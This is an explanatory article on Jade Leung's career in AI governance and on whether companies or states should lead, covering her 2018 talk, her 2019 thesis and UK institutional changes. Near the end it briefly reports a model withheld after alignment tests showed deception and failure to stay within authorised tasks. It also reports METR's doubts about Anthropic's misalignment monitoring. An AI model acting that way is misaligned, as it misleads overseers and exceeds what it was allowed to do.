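# Jade Leung's path from company-led AI governance to the UK government

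## Jade Leung's career and the question of who should govern AI

Jade Leung is a researcher and adviser from New Zealand who works on AI governance, meaning the norms, processes and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. She co-founded a research group on the subject at Oxford and ran governance work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She joined the UK government in October 2023 and was the Prime Minister's AI adviser from August 2025 to September 2026.

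People in this field disagree about whether private companies or states should take the lead, and Leung has worked for both. In a 2018 talk, she proposed that AI companies lead the first stage of governance while remaining accountable to the public. A year later, in her doctoral thesis, she predicted that states would take more control. Since 2023 she has worked for a public body that tests the companies' models. Her job history can't show whether she changed her mind, since people take jobs for many reasons, but it does show where she was working when she made each statement.

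### Governance, regulation and who leads

Regulation is governance through law, in which a legislature sets rules and an agency enforces them. Much of what happens to an AI model before its release is not set by law. Company engineers choose what to test for, and managers decide which results would delay a release. Governments and companies also make voluntary agreements. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. These evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, especially whether it could cause serious harm. By May 2024, although the UK had passed no new AI legislation, the Institute, which is the UK government's testing body, had examined at least one frontier model (one of the most capable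 general-purpose models of its time) before the developer released it.

The Institute is a good example of governance without regulation. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the Institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions, and would not certify any system as safe. Its job was to find out what new models can do and to build tools and evidence for the people who make rules. Who should lead AI governance is therefore a separate question from whether there should be laws about AI. Someone can want a strong public role without a statute, or a statute that leaves most of the judgement to companies.

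Laws can also fail when no institution can enforce them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, published in October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government created a factory inspectorate, which began with just four inspectors for thousands of mills.

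It matters who leads because early choices are hard to undo. Whoever runs the first tests decides which dangers to look for, how much risk is acceptable and who sees the results, and later rule-makers are likely to start from those decisions. Governments also need time to learn what a new technology does, and meanwhile it may spread so far through society that they can no longer easily intervene. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* uses the standard name for this problem, the Collingridge dilemma.

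The case for company-led governance rests mostly on what companies know. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to chair the UK's new AI taskforce, the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. Hogarth gave that figure in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), where he also wrote that the hardest part of the work had been persuading leading researchers to join the government, which could not match company pay. Researchers in industry also had far more computing power than those in universities or the public sector. Some people concluded from gaps like these that "there's no one in the government who could get it right", a view Hogarth's team quoted in its first report.

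The case for states governing AI is largely about incentives. A company that tests its own product has a financial interest in the result. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) warned that without a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". DSIT added that outsiders could not verify the results of tests inside the companies, and that only governments hold the secret knowledge that some national security tests require.

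A government can at least partly close a gap in expertise by hiring, as the UK set out to do, but hiring does not remove a company's conflict of interest. However, a public tester with no legal powers sees only what companies agree to show it, and in 2023 the UK's access to unreleased models depended on the companies' voluntary commitments.

### From Auckland to OpenAI

Leung's first field was environmental engineering. Universities New Zealand's announcement *Rhodes scholars are leaders for the world's future* (2015) shows that she had completed a first-class degree in the subject at the University of Auckland in three years and had won a Rhodes Scholarship for postgraduate study at Oxford. At the time, she planned a doctorate on water, energy and food, and on how policymakers might allow for the ways the three depend on one another. The Rhodes Trust's *Jade Leung*, a short biography from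 about the same time, describes a similar plan covering water, energy and transport, and says she was finishing a master's degree in environmental policy at Cambridge.

The doctorate that Leung completed in 2019 was on AI governance instead, according to *Jade Leung*, a profile on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). By then she had also helped to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which she helped to lead as Head of Research & Partnerships, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. The OECD profile says she was the first person in that post. The best source for the dates is a UKTN news report, *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister*, which says she held the role for almost three years before moving to OpenAI in 2021. That implies she started in about 2018 and was running research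 at GovAI when she gave the talk in favour of company leadership and while she was still writing her thesis.

The OECD profile also lists Leung as a partner at Apollo Projects, a venture capital fund. The fund's own description, which survives as a funding notice in Empower Innovation's *Apollo*, presents it as a project of Sam Altman and his brothers Max and Jack. They wanted to make quick early investments of up to $3 million in "moonshots", ideas that most investors find too risky or too difficult. According to a Forbes video on Dailymotion, Max Altman had increasingly handled the daily running of the brothers' earlier funds and continued to do so at Apollo, which soon expanded into more ordinary software companies. Mathews (2023), in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*, found that the university's endowment had put $18.7 million into Apollo.

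Sam Altman is also the chief executive of OpenAI. The OECD profile is undated but lists Leung's partnership at Apollo and her advisory post at OpenAI as current, so for a while she worked both for a company Altman ran and for a fund he had helped create. This is relevant to how close she was to the industry before 2023, but it is not evidence about her opinions.

Leung joined OpenAI as a governance and policy adviser in 2021, according to UKTN, and later became governance lead. Official pages confirm both posts. Hogarth gave the fullest official account of her work in the second progress report, where he wrote that she led the company's work on the governance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work). Her job centred on how governments should regulate frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, and on international governance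 and safety protocols for OpenAI's coming models.

### The move to government, and the Chief Technology Officer title

Leung joined what is now the AI Security Institute in the last weeks of its time as a taskforce. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and by September it was the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would take over its work. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the then technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, confirms that date (Donelan, 2023). The Institute opened on 2 November, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit, according to the government announcement *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It took its current name on 14 February 2025.

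Accounts differ on when Leung became the Institute's Chief Technology Officer. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, wrote that she left OpenAI in 2023 to take the post, and TIME magazine also dates the title to that move. The government's progress reports point to a later date. In the second, on 30 October 2023, Hogarth welcomed Leung as a new recruit and an expert in safety protocols and governance, and recommended her doctoral thesis, but did not mention a technology post. In the third, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced two new research directors in February 2024. The title first appears in the fourth, which the AI Security Institute published in May 2024, just before the AI summit in Seoul. It lists Leung's appointment as Chief Technology Officer among the Institute's actions "since February" and notes that she had joined the previous October.

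Leung joined in October 2023 and became Chief Technology Officer between February and May 2024. Later profiles tend to merge the two events, which makes them easy to confuse. The gap of a few months has some bearing on the question of who should govern AI, because the government first hired Leung for her knowledge of governance and safety protocols. Only afterwards did it put her in charge of technology at a testing organisation, which by then had just over 30 technical researchers.

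### Adviser to the Prime Minister

On 15 August 2025 the government published *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). Keir Starmer had been Prime Minister since his Labour government took office in July 2024. Leung was to report directly to Starmer and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and to divide her time between 10 Downing Street and the Institute, where she remained Chief Technology Officer.

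The government asked Leung to help make the UK the leading country both in benefiting from "transformative AI" and in preparing for its effects. It linked the post to economic growth and to the Plan for Change, Starmer's programme for government. Leung therefore advised the Prime Minister on how the UK could benefit from AI while helping to run the body that looked for its dangers. The announcement gave the adviser no power over companies or policy, and ministers still made the decisions.

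Leung's predecessor was Matt Clifford, a founder of the investment firm Entrepreneurs First. Markson reported that he had left at the end of July for personal reasons. Clifford first advised on AI under Sunak, was central to organising the Bletchley Park summit, and stayed on under Labour to lead the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to raise growth using AI. He welcomed the choice of Leung as "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser", and told UKTN readers that she offered experience in frontier labs, venture capital and government. He hoped she would make the UK "an AI winner".

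### The changes of 2026

In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister and quickly rearranged the government's technology work. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across departments and that early expert opinion was divided. AI policy, however, moved towards the centre of government. On 24 July the government announced an AI Taskforce in a Cabinet Office press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

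The AI Taskforce is separate from Hogarth's Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which set out to test models for danger. The new taskforce directs the government's whole AI strategy, with an emphasis on economic growth and on bringing AI into public services. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who reports to the Prime Minister. Narayan leads it as minister and attends Cabinet, and a senior civil servant, Ollie Ilott, runs it as director general, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The taskforce is part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. In the same announcement, the government moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute from the science department to this office, which brings the Institute closer to the Prime Minister than it had been for three years.

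Two months later, on 23 September 2026, the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would step back at the end of the month from both her full-time roles, as the Prime Minister's adviser and as the Institute's Chief Technology Officer. It gave "personal circumstances" as the reason.

Leung kept a role in government as Vice-Chair of the Institute and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, with a brief to continue giving strategic advice on AI safety and security. She also became a part-time Distinguished Visiting Fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University. In the same announcement, Narayan credited her with building up the Institute, securing an AI agreement between the UK and Ukraine, and establishing AI Growth Zones across the country, which suggests her job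 as an adviser had extended well beyond safety.

The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course", but a month later Burnham was still looking. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, describes a post that would cover frontier AI, the use of AI in public services, and AI's effect on jobs, particularly for new graduates. No successor had been announced by early December 2026.

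## The 2018 argument that AI companies should lead

Leung argued that companies should lead on AI governance in a talk at EA Global, a conference series for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The transcript, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019), was published on 8 April 2019, but she gave the talk in 2018, almost certainly at the London conference of 26 to 28 October (Centre for Effective Altruism, *EA Newsletter October 4, 2018*, 2018). The only other EA Global that year was in San Francisco in June (*Save the dates for EA Global*). Creighton wrote about Leung's recent San Francisco talk that August in *Governing AI* (2018), and a questioner at the talk on company leadership mentioned that she had last spoken at EA Global a few months earlier.

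Leung's position seems to have become stronger by October. In San Francisco, according to Creighton, she argued that anyone planning for AI governance had to consider private companies, because they led the research and were the only prominent actors openly trying to build AGI. By October she wanted those companies to lead AI governance. She was less confident about the details, and said in the August article that researchers did not yet have policy recommendations robust enough for the near term.

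Leung defined governance as a way of solving collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but no one wants to hold back alone. The work included setting rules, producing shared information and benchmarks, getting people to make commitments, giving them the means to carry those out, and checking that they comply. A company can do much of this without any legal power, so her argument rests partly on her definition. She admitted that nobody had settled what AI governance was for, since people did not know how safe was safe enough or how to share the benefits. In the meantime, she wanted to avoid rules too rigid to change and to bring in a wide range of views.

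### Why Leung thought states would struggle

Leung granted most of the usual case for states to lead. She agreed that they are the only legitimate political authorities, that only they can pass laws, and that they have a mandate to provide public goods nobody else would pay for. But she argued that they lacked the capacity to lead while people were still working out what AI governance should look like.

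Much of that objection rests on the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Legislators define what a law covers when they write it. Developers then move on, sometimes in sudden jumps, and the law still applies to the kind of system they used to build. AI is harder still to regulate because nobody knows how it will develop, so regulators need their own experts to judge which paths are likely. Without such experts, Leung expected governments either to clamp down early out of fear or to do too little, too late.

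Her other complaint was about geography. A government's authority mostly stops at its border, while AI companies hire and sell around the world.

Leung offered no examples of governments getting AI wrong in these ways. The UK government's shortage of AI researchers in 2023 suggests she was right about expertise, at least at first. But a year of hiring eased much of that shortage, so lack of expertise was a weaker reason for companies to lead than it seemed in 2018.

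She had another worry about states, which is hard to reconcile with this one. In a 2018 EA Global workshop, *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, Leung and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute discussed whether researchers should talk to US national security agencies about advanced AI. Leung thought the agencies were more competent than many people assumed, and feared that they would treat a warning about AI as a reason to seek military advantage. Baum was less worried, pointing out that officials had already heard the idea of runaway AI and that they varied widely in their skills and outlook. If Leung was right about the agencies' competence, part of the state could move quickly on AI.

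### Why labs looked better placed

Leung used "private AI labs" to mean mainly companies, but also privately funded nonprofits and university groups with strong links to industry. These labs were making the major breakthroughs. Their staff understood the technology and saw new results before anyone else, so they could design rules for systems still to come. She said they did not face the pacing problem. They also had suppliers, employees and customers in many countries, and were used to dealing with local, national and international demands at once.

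The point about early information is the stronger of the two. A company can operate worldwide without having any authority over its competitors, and competition makes this a collective action problem. A lab that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a lab that doesn't. An engineer can also know how a model works without knowing how much risk the public should bear.

People still make the arguments about speed and inside knowledge. The Partnership on AI's *Corporate AI Governance Matters Now More Than Ever*, written ahead of the India AI Impact Summit, described regulation as slow by design and said companies had a unique view of the risks in their own businesses. It concluded that government action could not be the only solution, which is a much weaker claim than that companies should lead.

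### Why companies might act for the public good

Leung assumed that companies pursue profit, and argued that this motive could lead them to act in ways that are good for society, which she called "prosocial" behaviour.

One reason for companies to lead was fear of bad regulation. Leung said American biotechnology companies had lost money to export controls and blanket bans on some products, and companies in several industries had fought expensive court cases over rules they had done little to shape. A company that deals with the harms it causes gives the government less reason to step in. If the government wants what is good for the public, the company should end up doing roughly what a good regulator would have asked.

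This case for trusting companies only works if they expect governments to act, but Leung also argued that governments are slow and poorly informed. If she was right, companies have less to fear from them, and lobbying against a law may be cheaper than removing the need for one.

She put more weight on pressure from the public and employees. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently faced a backlash over AI products, and she thought they responded because they stood to lose customers and staff. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), a paper on who can influence AI companies, also uses the example of Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

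But the pressure did not work on every company. An audience member pointed out that since the Google engineers' protest, Google had said it would not sell AI to the government, while Microsoft had said it would. Leung agreed that some companies care about such questions and some don't, "and they can get away with it". This is a serious concession, because in a collective action problem the careless companies can undo much of what the careful ones achieve.

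The last incentive Leung listed for companies was survival. Companies need working markets and stable societies, so a far-sighted one should want to prevent an AI disaster. But every company has this incentive, and each might still prefer that its competitors slow down instead.

### The DNA-synthesis example

Leung cited precedents for her proposal. Companies had set early standards for encryption products, and some published their carbon footprints or exposure to climate risk though no law required it. Her clearest example came from companies that make DNA to order.

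A laboratory sends a DNA synthesis company a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Someone could use the same service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus, so the companies began on their own initiative to screen orders for signs of malicious use. Leung said most of the American industry had been screening for a couple of years before screening became US policy.

The example was useful to Leung because companies acted before the government did. They could see the risk in their own order books before officials could, and they tried out a method that spread through the industry. The government could then adopt a working practice instead of inventing one. Leung hoped that AI labs would do the same for safety.

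The comparison has limits. The guidance that the US Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2010 was itself voluntary, so a company that skipped screening broke no law. Screening also leaves the business largely intact, because the company turns away only a few suspicious orders. An AI lab may have to decide that its main product is too dangerous to release, perhaps while a competitor is about to launch something similar. The DNA companies showed that an industry can act before the state does, but not that it will when acting is very expensive.

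### The limits Leung set, and the questions she could not answer

Leung said companies needed to lead but could not do everything. They cannot pass laws, their interests sometimes diverge from the public's, and outside groups often need to check that they keep their promises. She wanted the private sector to lead governance that was "publicly engaged and publicly accountable", and expected others to follow once companies had shown what worked. She did not say how long the formative stage would last or who would decide that it was over.

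Several questions afterwards were about whether this could work. One person asked why anyone should trust companies with the largest problems when they had not fixed algorithms that discriminated by race. Leung replied that her model needed enough outside pressure to affect profits, and that there might not have been enough over algorithmic bias. She thought this was partly because researchers still disagreed about what counted as fair, which made it hard to show when a company had failed. The same difficulty applies to more advanced AI, because the public can punish a company for harm it can see, but a model's dangerous abilities may stay hidden until someone uses them.

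Asked about small companies, she said they had little influence over governments but could sometimes change larger companies from within. For example, she thought DeepMind, the British AI lab that Google bought, had affected how Google saw safety.

Another questioner agreed with the whole talk but was deeply concerned that AI labs are neither democratic nor representative. Leung answered, "I don't know, people. I don't know." She suggested it might be worth giving up some democratic control in exchange for speed and better-designed rules. She also said that only a handful of labs mattered very much, so people could try to persuade their founders individually, and that a couple of labs had been open and consistent about their views.

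She then acknowledged that none of this gave the public any recourse if a lab went the wrong way, which she called "a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve". This is a large gap in a proposal for publicly accountable governance, because accountability requires that someone be able to act when a company fails, and persuading a founder works only while the founder is willing to listen.

### Objections from readers and a colleague

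The sharpest reply came from a reader who commented on Leung's transcript on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site. The reader thought she had made a straw man of regulation and described industry too favourably. The reader argued that a government can set broad principles and let experts fill in the details, let companies choose their own methods if they show they have taken suitable precautions, or make senior managers legally responsible for what goes wrong. The reader gave the British regulators of fertility treatment and nuclear power as good examples.

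This is a good answer to the pacing problem, because a rule requiring an operator to prove its reactor is safe does not go out of date when engineers change the design. It helps less with expertise, since the regulator still has to judge whether the proof is sound.

Another commenter proposed self-regulatory organisations as a natural extension of Leung's position. These are industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their own members, often under a government agency's supervision. They would still draw on the companies' knowledge, and they could discipline a company that cut corners, but only if the company could not leave the organisation.

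One reader thought Leung had conceded too much to states, since companies earn authority when people freely choose their products, just as governments earn it by passing good laws. But an AI system may also harm people who never chose it.

A few years later, another reader asked whether people at GovAI still agreed with the talk. Markus Anderljung, who worked there and is now its Director of Policy and Research (GovAI, *Markus Anderljung*), gave his own view. *All of MarkusAnderljung's Comments + Replies* includes part of his reply. The reply is undated, but it mentions the European Commission's proposal for AI legislation, so he probably wrote it in 2021.

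Anderljung had moved away from Leung's claims that states were ill-equipped and that companies were better placed, because he thought the situation had changed a great deal. AI policy had become much more prominent in politics and the media, and people had a better idea of what sensible policy looked like. He reasoned that governments were going to act anyway, so people in the field should try to steer them in good directions. He also doubted that one answer could cover all of AI governance. He thought companies were probably best placed to help develop standards that might later inform laws, but he would not expect them to work out how the US should update its competition law.

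He was closer to Leung on incentives. He agreed that companies have reasons to act well and that others can strengthen those reasons, but he was not sure they outweigh a company's other incentives. He also did not think Leung had believed in 2018 that the big technology companies would act in the public interest overall. These were quick thoughts, and he warned that colleagues at GovAI might disagree, so the change of view is his and not the group's. His later work is consistent with that change. He advised the UK Cabinet Office on AI regulation and became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed licensing, audits and whether companies would willingly accept regulation.

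### How companies have behaved since

By 2025 there was much more evidence on whether AI companies would restrain themselves. The International AI Safety Report's Second Key Update, from November 2025, counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangers a developer will look for and what precautions it will take. That is roughly what Leung had hoped for, but the update also found that the effect of these frameworks was uncertain. Outsiders can use them to compare what a company does with what it promised, though the company can usually change its promises.

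OpenAI gave a stronger demonstration in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's decision to give up the launch after these results is good evidence for Leung's claim that companies can restrain themselves when they lose something by doing so.

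OpenAI's reasons for the decision are less clear. Customers don't want a model that deceives them, so the decision may have been good for business as well as safety. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and another company could have chosen a lower standard. The case is weak evidence of what a lab would do if a model were dangerous to the public but very useful to its customers.

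Leung had counted on the public to push companies towards better behaviour. In October 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development and preferred oversight like that for medicines to self-regulation by the industry. On these figures, much of the public would rather have the state push companies to behave better.

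The most detailed outside check came in October 2026 from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It reviewed a report in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, claimed that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

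Anthropic deserves some credit because it assessed its own risks in writing and an outside group, METR, was able to examine and criticise the assessment, much as Leung said should happen. But the review counts against her claim that labs escape the pacing problem. Anthropic had the expertise and the early information, yet METR still doubted that the company could tell how risky its own models were. METR could publish those doubts but could not make Anthropic act on them.

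## The 2019 thesis and its prediction of growing state control

Leung submitted her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, in July 2019, about nine months after she argued at EA Global that companies should lead AI governance. Leung (2019) set out to predict who would govern AI, rather than recommend who should, as she had in the talk. She expected governments to take more control than many people then thought likely.

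Leung studied older technologies that resembled AI, looked for a common pattern in how governments, companies and researchers had cooperated and fought over them, and assumed that AI would roughly follow the same pattern.

### What makes a technology strategic and general purpose

Leung called this class of technologies "strategic general purpose technologies" and defined it by three properties. The first is economic value that developers can capture, which gives companies a reason to invest. The second is importance to security, either because armed forces can use the technology or because it can cause serious harm through attacks, accidents or slower effects such as a race that discourages safety standards. The third is usefulness across the economy, as with electricity or computers.

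She scored seven candidates and studied the three highest-scoring ones: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She left out nuclear technology because its uses were too narrow. Microprocessors scored high on economic value and breadth but low on security. That security rating now looks too low, because advanced chips have been the main target of US export controls on AI since 2022.

Leung chose three American case studies because the United States led these industries for much of the twentieth century. The pattern may not hold for a smaller country that hosts few of the leading companies. She built her model partly from earlier scholarship and partly from what she called "general intuition", then refined it as she worked through the cases. A good fit between the model and those cases is therefore weaker evidence than if she had settled on the model first.

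### Three actors and three phases

Each actor in the model has fixed goals, but its means of pursuing them and the limits it faces change as the technology matures.

| Actor | Goals | What grows | What shrinks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Economic growth, military leadership, lower risk | Use of its power to make law | Share of research funding, ability to innovate | Public concern |
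| Firms | Profit | Research funding, ability to innovate | Nothing in the model | Law, public concern |
| Researchers | Pursuing research | Nothing in the model | Importance of their ability to innovate | Law, dependence on others' money |

Two actors cooperate when their goals align and one has something the other lacks. For example, the state wants advanced technology, and firms can build it. Two actors conflict when their goals differ and at least one can obstruct the other. Firms want to sell worldwide, while the state wants to keep the technology from its rivals. Leung expected this conflict to grow.

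The life cycle starts with "emergence and promise", when researchers make the basic discoveries. The state pays for most of this work because private investors find it too uncertain. The next phase, "commercialisation and proliferation", begins once companies see a way to make money. Markets spread abroad, armed forces take an interest, and people start to worry about misuse. In the last phase, "consolidation and contestation", a few large firms dominate. Their conflict with the state intensifies, typically after an accident or attack frightens the public and gives politicians a reason to regulate.

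The model still assumes that the state lacks expertise, as Leung had stressed in her talk, but it also assumes that the state's power to make law matters more as the technology matures.

### Cryptography, from secret science to consumer product

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States belonged almost entirely to the government. The National Security Agency (NSA) needed strong codes to protect American secrets, but it also had to read foreign communications, which became harder as strong codes spread.

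In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, invented public key cryptography, which lets people who have never communicated before exchange secret messages. Three researchers at MIT produced a working version, RSA, two years later. The NSA wanted to stop these researchers from publishing. In 1977 it told the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of the work, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control of cryptography research. When a foundation official challenged this, the NSA backed down and offered to review grant proposals instead. An NSA employee also warned the organisers of an engineering conference that papers on encryption could break the law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the NSA tried to impose secrecy on two outside researchers' patent applications and gave up both times after public protests.

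The NSA had more success with IBM, whose algorithm became the government's Data Encryption Standard in 1977. At the agency's insistence, IBM first shortened the key by more than half, which made the code much easier to break by trying every possible key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke it this way with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

During the 1980s, banks and other businesses began to need encryption, and the Reagan administration gave the NSA wider authority over information security. The agency wanted to restrict what researchers could publish, but the panel that considered the idea would accept only a voluntary review. Many academics sent in their papers, and the NSA reportedly suggested changes to fewer than a tenth of them. It demanded that one paper, by Ralph Merkle at Xerox, stay unpublished. Xerox complied, but a reviewer leaked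 the paper online, and the NSA withdrew the demand.

By then, the NSA was more worried about products. It tried to replace the Data Encryption Standard with secret algorithms on tamper-proof chips. This angered companies that had already spent heavily on the standard and suspected the NSA would be able to read everything. The government renewed the standard in 1988 over the agency's objections. Less visibly, some companies willingly developed products with the NSA because it brought them government customers.

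The conflict became public in the 1990s. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt phone calls but let law enforcement obtain the keys. All but two of the 320 public comments were negative, and researchers at AT&T found that users could easily bypass the mechanism. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices to start the market, but companies sold fewer than 8,000 others. A second version, which left the keys with private third parties, also failed.

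Export controls gave the government more leverage. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but only much weaker products abroad, and because many of them built a single version for both markets, Americans often got the weaker one too. Foreign companies met the demand for stronger products. One industry count from the time listed 210 encryption products made abroad and 288 in the United States. Under the same rules, prosecutors investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann for three years over PGP, a free program for encrypting email, before dropping the case in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, whom the government had stopped from publishing an encryption program, won in two federal courts on free speech grounds. The administration relaxed the controls in 1998 and again in January 2000, largely on the companies' terms.

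The NSA then publicly supported strong encryption and bought more of it from companies. But in 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the agency had been secretly weakening commercial encryption. Apple, Google and others responded by strengthening their products. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way to unlock the phone.

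The state tried for forty years to restrict cryptography and lost most of the public battles. It did better in secret, and with firms that the public rarely noticed, such as telecommunications companies. This fits Leung's model, in which the state tries harder as a technology matures, but it fits less well if she is read as predicting that the state will succeed. Encryption is mathematics and software, which people can easily copy and send abroad. AI models are software too, but companies need huge numbers of specialised chips to train the best ones, and customs officers can stop chips at the border. AI may therefore be easier to control than cryptography was.

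### Aerospace, biotechnology and where the model failed

Aerospace companies fought with the state much less, because they depended on it. The US government funded the early research and remained an essential customer, and even newer companies such as SpaceX competed for NASA contracts. The government still tightened controls on satellite exports as it grew more worried about China.

Biotechnology began as publicly funded civilian research. Private investment soon overtook state funding, helped by the court case *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, which led to a rise in patents. Security became a central concern much later, especially after the anthrax attacks of 2001, when Congress restricted some foreign researchers' access to sensitive work.

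Leung compared all three histories with her model. Three trends from the model appeared in every case: research funding shifted from the state to firms, the state increasingly needed commercial technology, and the state tried to stop firms from spreading that technology abroad.

The model predicted public pressure poorly. Leung had expected firms to face a backlash for selling to the state, but found this only in cryptography. She had also expected researchers to clash with firms over ethics, but found this only in biotechnology, where they argued about patents and openness. She concluded that the evidence did not justify much confidence in this part of the model.

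She suggested three reasons for the model's errors. Technologies differed in whether they had started in defence or civilian research, industries differed in whether they needed the state as a customer, and firms differed in how much the public could hurt them. Apple, for example, has to care what its users think, while a company that runs cables can usually ignore public opinion. These explanations are sensible, but Leung arrived at them after seeing where the model had gone wrong, and she acknowledged that three cases were too few to test some of their implications.

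In Leung's case studies, public pressure was patchy and mostly affected companies that sold directly to the public. This is a problem for her 2018 talk, in which she had relied on customers and employees to push companies towards good behaviour.

### The predictions for AI

Leung thought that AI had entered its commercial phase in 2013 and that the state was already becoming more active. Congress had barely discussed AI before 2016, but its members introduced six AI bills in 2017 and 2018. In August 2018, a new law strengthened the government's power to block foreign investment in American technology companies. That November, the Commerce Department announced that it was considering export controls on a list of emerging technologies, and the section on AI was the longest.

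In the abstract of *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung predicted that law would constrain AI firms more and that the state would press them harder to serve national security. Some firms would face protests over this, while others would sell to the state "with little friction". Researchers would lose political influence. The state would become more willing and more able to control AI, using tools such as export controls. Leung described these predictions as conservative by design because she assumed that AI would not be very different from what came before. She gave no dates in the abstract, so it is hard to say when a prediction has failed.

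The prediction about export controls has held up best. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended controls to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. The government has kept using export controls but has also loosened them when there was money to be made, much as it did with encryption.

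AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that on 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls, covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need to follow the rules when they deployed restricted models overseas, but not when they offered access through a website or app. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Leung had studied only American cases, so the proposal is some evidence that the pattern is not limited to the United States. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, where controls would face the same problem as they did with encryption.

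Leung was right about the national security pressure on firms, but her division of them into two stable camps looks too simple. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons. Google dropped that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had willingly sold to the military until they disagreed about the terms.

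The evidence on law is more mixed. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California passed a law on frontier AI safety the following month. The White House has mostly relied on agreements. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Trump clearly has influence over these six rivals if he can get them to accept deadlines, but a voluntary accord is closer to what Leung recommended in her talk than to the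 legal constraints she predicted in her thesis.

The prediction about researchers' influence is the hardest to judge, partly because Leung defined researchers as people in universities and nonprofits, then used protests by company employees as her main AI examples. Matt Clifford interviewed her about the thesis for his podcast *Thoughts in Between* in January 2021, and the topics included the role and power of talent. She later succeeded Clifford as the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

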